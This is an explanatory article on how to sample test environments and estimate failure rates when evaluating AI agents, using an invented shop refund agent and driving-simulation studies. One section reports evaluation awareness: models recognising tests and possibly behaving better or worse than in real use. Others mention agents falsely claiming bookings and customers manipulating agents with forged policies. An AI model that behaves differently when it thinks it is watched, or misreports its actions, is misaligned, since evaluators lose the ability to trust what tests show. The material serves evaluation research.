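# Sampling test environments and simulating deployment changes when evaluating AI systems

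## What it means to test on a distribution of environments

Testing an AI system means running it in some situations, scoring what it does, and using the scores to judge how it will behave in others. The test situations rarely match those the system meets after release. A company may try out a customer-service chatbot on a few hundred written cases and then release it to a million customers. Evaluators can treat this as a sampling problem: they describe the situations the system could meet, assign each a probability, draw some of them for the test, and ask how well the average score will hold after release. It often holds less well than people hope. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from September 2026, Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research said it is "very difficult" to make test results informative outside the test settings.

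### Agents, environments and episodes

The agent is the AI system under test, whether it only answers questions or also acts through tools. For a system built on a language model, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) counts the model together with its harness, the software that passes inputs to the model and carries out its tool calls. Strictly speaking, a new harness therefore makes a new agent, and the old test results may not apply to it.

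The environment is everything the agent encounters in a test: the task, users, tools, data, rules and any other actors. An episode is one complete run of the agent in one environment (Anthropic calls this a "trial"). In *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, each environment contains databases, tools for reading and changing them, a written company policy, and a customer played by a second language model, which works from an instruction that the agent cannot see. The episode opens with the customer's request. The agent talks to the customer, calls tools and consults the policy. A program then checks the final state of the database and what the agent told the customer. Checking the database matters because, as Anthropic points out, an agent can say it has booked a flight when no reservation exists.

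Language models produce different outputs from run to run, so the same agent can pass in an environment on one run and fail on another. Each pairing of agent and environment therefore has a probability of failure, and a single episode gives little information about it.

### The expected score

The target distribution consists of the environments the agent will meet in deployment, each with its probability. The test distribution consists of the environments the evaluator samples from, again each with its probability. If D stands for either one, the quantity that a test estimates is the expected score:

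R(agent, D) = Σ D(e) × s(agent, e), summed over all environments e

Here D(e) is the probability of environment e, and s(agent, e) is the agent's average score over repeated episodes in it. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the same formula for agents that learn by trial and error, and uses the word "context" for whatever determines the environment. A context can be as simple as the random seed that generates one level of a video game. In Procgen, a suite of such games, researchers usually train an agent on 200 levels and then test it on the full range of levels. The game and the scoring stay the same, but R has one value for the training levels and another for the full range because these are different distributions.

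If each failed episode scores 1 and every other episode scores 0, R is the failure rate, which is the share of episodes, under a stated distribution, in which the agent does what it should not. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define the failure probability of cars and aircraft this way in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*.

The failure rate R depends on both the agent and the distribution D, so an agent's failure rate is defined only for a given D. Kaur (2026) argues more broadly in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured rate of harm depends on the model, the method of eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol. Changing any of the last four changes the measured rate, even if the model stays the same.

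Even "the score on this benchmark" does not fully specify the distribution D. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have a wider margin of error because they must account for chance in which questions were included. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy. An evaluator who wants to draw conclusions about deployment nearly always needs to estimate generalized accuracy.

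### A shop's refund agent

Suppose an online shop wants to let an agent handle refunds. The agent reads the order database and the returns policy, talks to the customer, and can pay out money. It fails if it pays a refund the policy forbids or refuses one the policy grants. Most requests are routine, such as an unworn coat sent back in the first week. Some are ambiguous, such as a gift without a receipt. In a few, the customer tries to manipulate the agent by inventing a manager who has already approved the refund or by pasting in a forged policy. All numbers for this shop are invented for illustration.

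| Kind of request | Share of conversations | Failure rate | Failures per 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 0.1% | 9 |
| Ambiguous | 9% | 1% | 9 |
| Manipulative | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| All | 100% | 0.28% | 28 |

The overall rate is the formula at work:

0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.0028, or 0.28%

Manipulative requests make up one conversation in a hundred but cause more than a third of the failures. A test made only of manipulative requests would give a failure rate of 10%, about 36 times the shop's rate, and a test made only of routine requests would give 0.1%, roughly a third of the shop's rate. Both figures are correct values of R for their own D, but neither is a forecast for the shop.

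A skewed test can also lead an evaluator to choose the wrong agent. A rival agent might fail on 0.3% of routine requests, 1% of ambiguous ones and 2% of manipulative ones. On the manipulative test, it fails one-fifth as often as the first agent. In the shop, it would fail 0.38% of the time, which is worse than the first agent, because it makes more errors on the routine requests that nearly everyone makes. If manipulated refunds cost the shop far more than other mistakes, the score should weight errors by their cost, and the rival may then come out ahead. An evaluator who measures the failure rate separately for each kind of request, or stratum, can calculate the overall rate for any mix.

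### Why a test result can differ from deployment

Even a sample from the right distribution can be too small to show what the agent does. If 500 conversations are drawn at random from the shop's real mix, there is about a one in four chance that the agent fails in none of them.

More data fixes that, but it doesn't fix a test with the wrong mix of environments. Suppose the evaluator took the shares in the table from spring traffic, and before Christmas the manipulative share rises to 3% while the routine share falls to 88%. The failure rate becomes 0.48% even though the agent hasn't changed. This error is the distance between R(agent, target) and R(agent, test). For the all-manipulative test it is almost ten percentage points, however many conversations the evaluator runs. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), which studies self-revising agents, takes the largest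 such distance over every version that the revision process might adopt next, so that one bound covers them all.

Deploying the agent can also change the target mix. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to a system once it is in use, so data from before its release describe conditions that the release has since changed. If one customer posts a story that reliably gets refunds out of the agent, the manipulative share will rise above 1%. This is a position paper and doesn't settle how large the effect would be for any particular product, but it gives a reason to treat the target distribution as a forecast and record when it was made.

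A simulated user, tool or setting may also lack fidelity, meaning that it doesn't behave like the real one. The shop's simulated customers might quote the right order number and accept the first refusal, while real customers mistype the number and argue. The test would then understate failures on ambiguous requests. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared human and simulated customers on 165 *τ-bench* tasks and found that they behaved differently.

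An unrealistic test environment can cause larger errors than a wrong mix of environments. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured the two effects separately in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 paper from OpenAI. They forecast a new model's failure rates by replay, which means giving the model the recorded beginnings of real conversations and letting it continue them. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay set-up and the live product. Without those differences, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They also note that the two errors can partly cancel, so an accurate forecast does not prove that each part of it was sound.

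Finally, the agent may behave differently because it recognizes that it is in a test. The refund agent might see that every customer is called "Test User", conclude that nobody is waiting for money, and follow the policy more strictly than it would in the shop. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and today's models are good at it. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label records of its own runs, it classified 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions.

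It is less clear how recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that recognition can bias results in either direction, since a model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has consequences. In 2025 experiments summarized in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Abdelnabi and Salem made models more or less aware of being tested and found effects that differed between models in both size and direction. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models say they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. Because the evidence is mixed, evaluators have no standard correction to apply. The same paper mentions a case in which an outside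 evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

### Changes before and during an episode

Deployment conditions also change, and a test can include these changes. A static shift is a change the evaluator makes before the episode starts and holds fixed throughout. A runtime change happens while the episode is running, and the schedule is the rule that sets when it happens.

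Suppose the shop cuts its return window from 30 days to 14. In a static shift, the new policy is in place before the customer writes, and the test measures whether the agent can work with a different rule. In a runtime change, the policy changes at the fifth message, after the agent has read the old version and told the customer that the coat qualifies. The result then depends on whether the agent checks the policy again before issuing the refund, and on how it handles a promise the shop no longer backs. An agent that always passes the static version could still fail the runtime version every time.

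Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, similarly distinguish changes that separate training from deployment from changes during ongoing interaction, and they hold that robustness to one kind of change does not establish robustness to another. They also usefully distinguish a shift from the environment's normal working. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule are part of that normal working, and a shift occurs only when the rule itself changes. In the shop, a policy that changes in mid-conversation is a runtime change, but a parcel whose status goes from "shipped" to "delivered" is not.

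The expected score covers both static shifts and runtime changes. In the 2021 survey's version of the formula, the context stays fixed within an episode, so the formula applies directly to static shifts. For runtime changes, the evaluator can include the schedule of changes in the environment's description. "Window drops to 14 days at message five" then describes one environment, which has its own probability under D. Choosing what to change and when is a separate design question.

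### Three purposes, three kinds of sample

How an evaluator should draw environments depends on what the test is for. Williams and colleagues observe that companies' evaluations before a release generally try both to stress-test a model in rare situations and to learn how often it will misbehave. These two goals need different samples. To estimate an average rate, the evaluator needs a sample that follows the target distribution, or departs from it in a known way that they can correct for afterwards. A thousand conversations from the shop's real mix would contain about three failures. That sample would represent the shop fairly but give an engineer little to learn from.

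Sampling from the target distribution can be a hindrance when the goal is to find failures. Testing a thousand manipulative conversations would turn up about a hundred failures, and the evaluator could look for more by rewriting the messages that came closest to causing one. However, the evaluator can't calculate how often failures would occur in deployment from that count without also knowing that manipulative conversations make up 1% of the total. Corso and colleagues call this kind of search falsification. They also describe a hybrid task, finding the most likely failure, which searches for failures but ranks them by their probability in the real environment. That ranking is useful to a team that can fix only a few problems before launch.

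Bounding the worst case depends only on the range of possible environments, not their probabilities. The 10% for manipulative requests is an average, and one forged email among them may work every time. Sampling can find such an email but cannot rule one out. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

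A guarantee needs some kind of proof. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook on safety-critical systems by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, therefore treats formal methods separately from those based on sampling. One formal method is reachability analysis, which works out every state a system could get into. Corso and colleagues warn that formal verification has trouble scaling, and that neural networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for it. For something like the refund agent, the practical bound is more likely to come from the environment. If the payment tool allows one refund per conversation and rejects any amount over $100 without a human's approval, no conversation can cost the shop more than $100 in unapproved refunds, whatever the customer writes or the agent decides. Someone can check that bound by reading the tool's code line by line.

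## Specifying the environment distribution

Before drawing environments for the test, the evaluator should write down the distribution they will come from. The evaluator first states which deployment the test represents and chooses the unit to sample. The evaluator then lists the factors that vary, gives each one a range and probabilities, states which factors occur together, and excludes impossible combinations. Finally, the evaluator reads a sample by hand and records what the test omits.

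### The deployment, the unit and the factors

A useful description of the deployment names the users, the tools, the rules and the period that the forecast covers. For the refund agent, it might read "English-language chats about refunds on the shop's website, October to December, under the 30-day returns policy". A description like "customer service" would leave open whether phone orders count. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from a network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to define what they are measuring, acknowledge what they exclude, and match the interaction style and task complexity to real use. That advice is for people who pick existing benchmarks. NIST released a draft method in August 2026 for organizations that build their own tests. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the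 method starts from the organization's own objectives.

The unit is what a single draw produces, such as a message, a conversation, a task or a whole day of operation. The failure rate is the share of units that contain a failure, so it depends on which unit is chosen. The refund agent fails in 0.28% of conversations (all the shop's numbers are invented for illustration). If it sends eight messages per conversation and each failed conversation contains one failed message, it fails in 0.035% of messages. If the shop handles 2,000 conversations a day and failures are independent, 99.6% of days contain at least one failure.

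The unit also determines which failures the test can detect. For example, a customer might get a refund in one chat and get the same refund again the next day. A test of single conversations would miss the duplicate payment, so the unit would need to be longer, such as one customer's conversations over a week. A good rule is to use the smallest unit that contains each relevant failure from start to finish.

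A factor is a feature of the environment that varies in deployment and could change what the agent does. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), de Gelder and Op den Camp measured how much the choice of factors affects test results. UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane-keeping systems, describes each traffic situation by a few numbers. For example, a car braking ahead is described by its starting speed, final speed and a steady deceleration. They took real maneuvers from drone recordings of German motorways and simulated each one as recorded, then simulated versions of it rebuilt from several such short descriptions. They then compared which simulations a model driver failed, either by crashing or by coming too close to a crash.

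For braking cars, the regulation's description missed many of the failures that occurred with the recorded movements. When a car pulled out of the lane and revealed a slower one, a description with constant speeds and an instant lane change missed almost all the failures of two of the four model drivers. When a car cut in, an instant lane change generally caused false failures instead, because the driver had less time to react. Adding factors can fix such errors, but each new factor makes the joint probabilities harder to estimate.

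The same comparison would work for a language-model agent. The shop could rebuild fifty real conversations from their factor values, run the agent several times on both versions of each, and look for pairs with different failure rates. If the agent fails mainly on originals in which the customer attached a photo, the list needs a factor for attachments.

### Factors that occur together

The shop's evaluator might arrive at this list:

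| Factor | Values and shares | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of request | Routine 90%, ambiguous 9%, manipulative 1% | Account age |
| Account age | Under 30 days 10%, older 90% | 60% of manipulative requests come from new accounts |
| Delivery | Delivered 94%, in transit 6% | Condition of item |
| Condition of item | Unopened 70%, opened 30% | Only delivered items can be open |
| Refund tool | Works 99%, times out 1% | None |

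New accounts start 10% of all conversations but 60% of the manipulative ones. Suppose the agent fails on 15% of manipulative requests from new accounts, where it has no purchase history to check a story against, and on 2.5% of those from older accounts. Together these give the 10% failure rate for manipulative requests in the earlier table. An evaluator who draws the kind of request and the account age independently gets both shares right but the combinations wrong:

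| Per 10,000 conversations | Linked | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative, new account | 60 | 10 |
| Manipulative, older account | 40 | 90 |
| Other, new account | 940 | 990 |
| Other, older account | 8,960 | 8,910 |
| Failures on manipulative requests | 10 | 3.75 |
| All failures | 28 | 21.75 |

The hardest combination becomes six times rarer, and the overall failure rate falls from 0.28% to 0.22%. The evaluator has to check pairs of factors against the shop's records to find the mistake, because each factor's shares are correct when checked separately.

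Modeling every link between factors can give worse results than treating them as independent, because a joint distribution takes more data to fit. In *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric* (2022), de Gelder, Hof and colleagues fitted distributions to 1,150 recordings of a car braking ahead and 289 of a car cutting in. They generated scenarios from each fit and scored how far these lay from held-out recordings, so lower scores are better. In their main method, a joint fit scored better than an independent one for braking cars (0.84 against 0.99) but slightly worse for cut-ins (1.30 against 1.28). That method first compresses the data into factors with no linear correlation, which leaves less for a joint fit to capture. With hand-picked factors, assuming independence gave better scores in some comparisons and much worse ones in others.

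These scores average over all scenarios, so a fit can score well and still get a rare combination wrong. It makes sense to use limited data to estimate the links that involve hard cases, such as the link between manipulation and account age, and to treat the refund tool's timeouts as independent.

Some combinations cannot occur, such as an opened item that is still in transit. Physical scenes have many more of these impossible combinations. In *Scenic* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues point out that placing 12 cars uniformly at random would produce cars that face sideways or overlap. Scenic is a programming language for describing distributions of scenes. A user can place a car 20 to 40 meters ahead of the camera, facing roughly along the road, and add requirements that the program enforces either always or with a stated probability.

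Excluding some combinations changes the probabilities of the rest. In an example from the earlier paper, *Scenic* (2018), requiring a random number to exceed 0.5 makes it uniform between 0.5 and 1. If the shop's evaluator draws delivery and condition separately and discards every opened item in transit, the share of items in transit drops from 6% to 4.3%. Drawing delivery first, and condition only for delivered items, keeps the share at 6%.

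The evaluator should exclude only situations that cannot occur. For example, the distribution should include a customer who claims that a coat arrived torn while it is still in the warehouse, because a customer can make that claim and the agent has to deal with it.

Reading a sample by hand catches errors that nobody wrote a constraint against. Someone who knows the work can read fifty draws and ask whether each could happen, whether its label is right, and what the agent should do. The evaluator then lists the kinds of conversation the test left out next to the result, with an estimate of their share of traffic. If they make up 5% of the shop's real conversations, and the measured failure rate on the rest is 0.28%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.27% to 5.27%.

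### Where the probabilities come from

Deployment records, such as chat logs, show what happened and which factors occurred together. A new product has no records, but they are easy to collect once it is in use. Someone still has to label them and protect customers' privacy. According to *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for professional work, tasks made from real requests keep real material, but their coverage depends on the source and the filtering. The cases that matter most can also be mislabeled. If a forged policy fooled the shop's staff, the records show an ordinary refund, and the estimated share of manipulative cases is too low.

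A model fitted to real behavior can generate situations that nobody recorded, including other people's reactions to the agent. It requires data, training, and a separate check that the model behaves like the people it imitates. The model is least reliable where the data are sparse. De Gelder and colleagues warn that if the recordings contain no emergency braking or reckless cut-ins, their generator is unlikely to produce any.

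Experts can describe cases before launch, but this takes many hours of skilled work. *Work Agents* rates expert-designed tasks as having the most precise requirements. Experts are less reliable at estimating how often cases occur. A fraud specialist may know exactly what a forged policy looks like without knowing whether manipulation occurs in one conversation in 100 or one in 1,000. For the refund agent, the failure rate would be 0.28% at the higher frequency and 0.19% at the lower one, if routine requests replace the manipulation attempts. The evaluator should record the range and calculate the result at both ends.

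A language model can cheaply write hundreds of scenarios in any domain. But how often a theme appears in them depends on the prompt, the examples and the filter, and there's no reason to expect that frequency to match any deployment.

### A traffic distribution learned from recordings

The most detailed example of a fitted model comes from highway driving. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues wanted to estimate the probability that a self-driving car gets into a dangerous situation in ordinary traffic. For this they needed a distribution of ordinary traffic, including the behavior of other drivers. They call it the base distribution.

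They learned that behavior from NGSIM, a public dataset of vehicle movements taken from video of US roads. The simplest approach, training a neural network to predict a driver's next action from the current situation, performs poorly in situations missing from the recordings. The researchers instead used generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains two networks against each other. The generator drives a simulated car. Its inputs include the car's speed, its position in the lane and the distances to objects around it, and it outputs a probability distribution over throttle and steering. The discriminator takes a situation and an action and estimates the probability that they came from a real driver. The higher that probability is for the generator's driving, the more reward the generator earns. Because the generator practices in simulation, it also encounters situations that the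 recordings lack.

A single trained generator would give only one style of driving, so the researchers trained an ensemble and fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the 404 weights of the networks' last layer. Each simulation draws a new set of weights from this distribution and uses it to drive the surrounding cars. The simulated driver is new but should resemble those in the data. One weakness is that the networks also differ through chance in their training, so the spread between them may not match the spread between cautious and reckless people.

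The researchers learned only the driving behavior from data and assumed the starting conditions. Their test had six cars, including the one under test, on about 2 km of Interstate 80 in California. Each car started 80 to 120 meters along the road, within 25 centimeters of the middle of its lane, at 10 to 20 meters per second, with values near the middle of each range most likely. They drew position and speed independently, so a short gap was as likely at high speed as at low speed, although real drivers tend to leave more room when they go faster. No simulation started in a traffic jam, because the lowest starting speed was 10 meters per second (36 km/h).

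According to *The highD Dataset* (2018), NGSIM's recordings from two highway sites cover only 90 minutes of traffic from 2005 and 2006, and the raw data contain false collisions and physically illogical speeds. A model trained on the uncorrected data could learn these errors as driving behavior. Ninety minutes of traffic is also unlikely to include many real emergencies.

O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that such data cannot show how people drive around a self-driving car, and that the accident probability is meaningful only if the base distribution can be estimated. They add that their search for rare accidents can still find dangerous situations when the distribution is wrong. An engineer could address those situations without trusting their estimated probabilities.

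### Scenarios written by a language model

In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), Jia, Tong and colleagues had a language model write most of a safety test for agents. They divided unsafe behavior into 16 subcategories, such as misreading the user's intent or trusting a misleading document. For each, they specified how the failure arises, what the agent may do, which tools it has, how a user might pressure it, and what counts as unsafe. Experts wrote seven complete scenarios per subcategory, and GPT-5.4 generated 100 more from the specification and the examples.

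Claude Opus 4.7 then scored the candidates, and rule-based checks tested for faults such as hidden information leaking into what the agent sees. A selection program removed low-scoring candidates, limited how many could come from one domain or resemble each other, and kept 60 per subcategory. Adding the seven originals gave 67 scenarios per subcategory and 1,072 in total. In one scenario, the agent handles building permits, and the user presses it to close a file. According to a summary, all inspections passed, but in the source records a fire-safety inspection is still pending.

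Two annotators reviewed 160 of the generated scenarios, and 95.9% of their judgments were passes. To pass, a scenario had to score at least 3 out of 5 for label correctness, realism and tool design. However, the annotators spent an average of 45 seconds on each scenario, and they were students with a background in AI, not permit officials or other specialists. This check can catch nonsensical scenarios, but it is weak evidence that the scenarios resemble real work.

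Even if every scenario were perfectly realistic, the test's overall failure rate would not estimate the rate in deployment, because its mix of scenarios was not taken from any deployment. Across 12 models, agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of episodes. That figure gives all 16 subcategories equal weight, since each contributes 67 scenarios. But failure rates differ widely between subcategories. As scored by one of the judge models, the average was 78.0% for misleading context and 12.3% for failing to respond to an interruption. At those rates, a deployment with nine cases of misleading context for every interruption would have a failure rate of 71%, and one with the opposite mix would have 19%.

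Two further design choices mean that the 47.1% doesn't estimate a rate in real use. The selection program limited the number of similar scenarios, while real traffic repeats common cases. In every episode, a simulated user also pushes the agent toward the unsafe action, but many real conversations contain no such pressure. The comparisons between models are more useful because all 12 faced the same scenarios. Within a subcategory, they show which models take the unsafe action less often under that kind of pressure.

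An evaluator can use a language model to write the customers' stories while the shop's records determine how often each kind of case appears. A program first draws a combination from the factor table, such as a manipulative request from a new account about an opened item, and the model then writes a story to fit. The model still determines how convincing the story is, so someone has to compare the simulated customers with real ones.

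### Procedural generation and held-out seeds

A program can also build the whole environment, which is called procedural generation. The program takes a seed, a number that fixes all its random choices, so the same seed always produces the same environment. The evaluator reserves some seeds, called held-out seeds, for the test and keeps them out of training and tuning.

The practice developed in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error. Researchers often trained and tested game-playing agents on the same levels, so an agent could score well by memorizing which moves worked. Benchmarks such as Procgen generate levels, which let researchers test agents on ones they had not seen in training. A large drop in score on the new levels indicated that much of what the agent had learned applied only to the training levels.

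For the refund agent, each seed could produce an order database with different customers, prices and delivery dates. If the developers adjust the agent on seeds 1 to 500 and the evaluator tests it on seeds 501 to 1,000, the agent cannot pass by remembering the orders. NAAIMES recommends keeping benchmark questions or answers private for a similar reason.

Held-out seeds test whether the agent can handle new output from the same generator, but they cannot reveal a fault in the generator itself. If the generator never creates a customer who changes their mind halfway through, such customers will be missing from both sets of seeds. The agent may then score the same on both sets and still fail with every such customer in the real shop.

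### A wide range is not a representative one

Coverage is the share of relevant kinds of environment that appear in a test at least once. A test is representative if those kinds appear in the same proportions as in deployment. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, examined both properties for 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks in total. They used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to a US government catalog of occupations and work activities.

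Together, the benchmarks covered 85.4% of the skills in the catalog and 56.5% of the work domains, but they matched the proportions of real work much less closely. Most of the effort went into computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, although the researchers classed 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital. A large benchmark doesn't necessarily have wide coverage. WebShop has 12,251 tasks and covers 8.7% of the domains, while GDPval covers 47.8% with 220 tasks.

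US employment is only one possible target distribution. A company that sells a coding agent should expect mostly coding tasks, so the benchmarks' mix may be about right for it. The mismatch matters when someone presents an average benchmark score as evidence about work in general.

When the number of tests is fixed, there is also a tradeoff between coverage and representativeness. With 999 conversations, the shop could test 333 of each kind of request, or follow the real shares and get about ten manipulative ones. The even split measures the failure rate on manipulative requests much better, but its unweighted average failure rate would be 3.7%, about 13 times the shop's true rate. Weighting each kind's failure rate by its real share corrects that, but weighting can't correct for a kind of request the test left out.

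## Drawing the sample and stating its uncertainty

After specifying the test distribution, the evaluator has to decide how many episodes to run and in which environments. These choices determine the standard error of the measured failure rate, which is roughly how far a rate measured on a fresh sample would fall from the true rate for the test distribution. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate.

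### Simple random and stratified samples

For a simple random sample, the evaluator draws every environment independently from the test distribution and runs one episode in each. With a true failure rate p and n episodes, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The shop's refund agent fails in 0.28% of conversations (the shop's numbers are still invented for illustration), so 10,000 episodes give

√(0.0028 × 0.9972 / 10,000) = 0.00053, or 0.053 percentage points

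A typical test would produce 28 failures and an interval from about 0.18% to 0.38%. This design suits an evaluator who can sample freely from the target distribution, for example from unlabeled chat logs, but can't tell hard cases from easy ones beforehand.

An evaluator who can tell the kinds of request apart and knows their shares can use a stratified sample. The evaluator treats each kind as a stratum, fixes its number of episodes, measures its failure rate, and adds up the rates weighted by share. The simplest version samples in proportion to the real shares, with 9,000 routine requests, 900 ambiguous ones and 100 manipulative ones. This lowers the standard error only to 0.052 points, because it removes only the random variation in how many requests of each kind are drawn, and nearly all the variation lies within the strata.

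Stratifying helps more when results within a stratum are alike. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues grouped images by how likely a classifier was to label them correctly. This cut the number of hand-checked images needed about tenfold on one dataset and fivefold on another, but did not reduce it on a third.

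The evaluator can do better by running more episodes where results vary most. Neyman allocation gives each stratum episodes in proportion to its share multiplied by the standard deviation of a single episode's score, √(p(1 − p)):

| Kind of request | Share | Standard deviation | Share × standard deviation | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.90 | 0.0316 | 0.0284 | 7,040 |
| Ambiguous | 0.09 | 0.0995 | 0.0090 | 2,220 |
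| Manipulative | 0.01 | 0.3000 | 0.0030 | 740 |
| All | 1.00 | | 0.0404 | 10,000 |

The standard error is 0.0404 divided by √10,000, or 0.040 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 17,100 episodes to match it. The Neyman sample also contains about 103 failures, compared with 28 in a simple random sample of the same size, which gives engineers more to study. Importance sampling applies the same kind of oversampling to individual environments.

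The allocation depends on the failure rates the test is supposed to measure, so the evaluator has to guess them from a pilot or an earlier version of the agent. Moderate errors do little harm. If the evaluator expects one failure in 10,000 routine requests and the true rate is one in 1,000, the standard error is 0.046 points, still better than simple random sampling. If the evaluator expects one in 100,000, only about 1,920 episodes go to routine requests and the standard error rises to 0.066 points, worse than simple random sampling. Fogliato and colleagues give the same warning in general terms.

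Pilots need care for this reason. A pilot of 500 routine requests would show no failures about 60% of the time. An evaluator who put that zero into the formula would assign no episodes to routine requests, which make up 90% of the shop's traffic.

### Clustered samples and repeated runs

In a clustered sample, the evaluator draws groups and runs several episodes in each. This makes sense when creating a new environment takes much more work than running another episode in an existing one. For example, if a realistic order database takes a day to build, building 1,000 of them is impractical.

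The drawback is that episodes from the same group resemble each other. Suppose one environment contains a forged email that fools the agent almost every time, and another contains a clumsy lie that never works. Twenty runs with the forged email produce about twenty failures, but the evaluator has learned about only one forged email.

The within-environment correlation ρ (also called the intraclass correlation) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between environments. The rest comes from differences between runs in the same environment. If a single episode's score has variance σ², and the evaluator runs m episodes in each of n environments, the variance of the average score is

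ρσ²/n + (1 − ρ)σ²/(nm) = (σ²/nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Without clustering it would be σ²/nm. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) applies to repeated runs of coding tasks. For 50 environments with 20 runs each and a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 1,000 episodes are therefore worth about 1,000 / 6.7 = 149 independent ones. Other ways of spending 1,000 episodes compare as follows:

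| Environments | Runs in each | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.3 | 769 |
| 200 | 5 | 2.2 | 455 |
| 50 | 20 | 6.7 | 149 |
| 10 | 100 | 30.7 | 33 |

Even an unlimited number of runs in the 50 environments would be worth only 50 / 0.3 = 167 independent episodes.

A correlation of 0.3 is low for current benchmarks. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times on each question. They measured correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of research and tool-use questions. At 0.7, the 1,000 episodes in 50 environments would give about as much information as 70 independent episodes.

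In the paper's results, GPT-4o with web search answered 22.7% of GAIA's 53 easiest questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 14.0% to 31.4%. Treating the 3,392 runs as independent would have given a much narrower interval, from about 21.3% to 24.1%. The paper also prints a formula that assumes independence, which evaluators should not use for repeated runs.

For a fixed number of episodes, the average is most precise when the episodes are spread over as many environments as possible. When no more environments are available, extra runs in each one still help, up to a point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in which success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the variance of the average by a third and six cut it by five ninths, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

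The same arithmetic applies to harnesses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks and estimated how well each ranking would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete agents, each a model with its harness, scored 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models scored 0.15 to 0.84, because a different harness can favor a different model. Adding tasks, even infinitely many, would raise the model scores by at most about 0.10. The shop is testing one fixed agent, so it can spend its budget on environments, but anyone making a claim about the model needs to test it with more harnesses.

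### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Whether the interval should reflect differences between environments depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) works out the statistics for benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. An interval for benchmark accuracy reflects only how the model's answers vary from run to run, while one for generalized accuracy also reflects the choice of questions.

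Suppose the agent fails in 10% of the 1,000 episodes in 50 environments, again with a correlation of 0.3. The same data then give these intervals:

| Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in these 50 environments | 0.8 points | 8.4% to 11.6% |
| Failure rate in all environments drawn the same way | 2.5 points | 5.2% to 14.8% |
| Treating 1,000 episodes as independent | 0.9 points | 8.1% to 11.9% |

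The interval in the last row is slightly too wide for a claim about the 50 environments and much too narrow for a claim about new ones.

NIST finds a similar mismatch in common practice. Evaluators often divide the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. The resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some researchers now report both kinds of uncertainty. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) reports the error from rerunning the same fixed evaluation for its main score, and an error clustered by task for measures such as cost.

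Keller and colleagues recommend a third approach, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, a model of this kind assumes that

log(p/(1 − p)) = capability of the AI model − difficulty of the question

where p is the probability of a correct answer. The analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the data. Generalized accuracy is then the average of p over the whole curve, including difficulties that no question in the benchmark happens to have.

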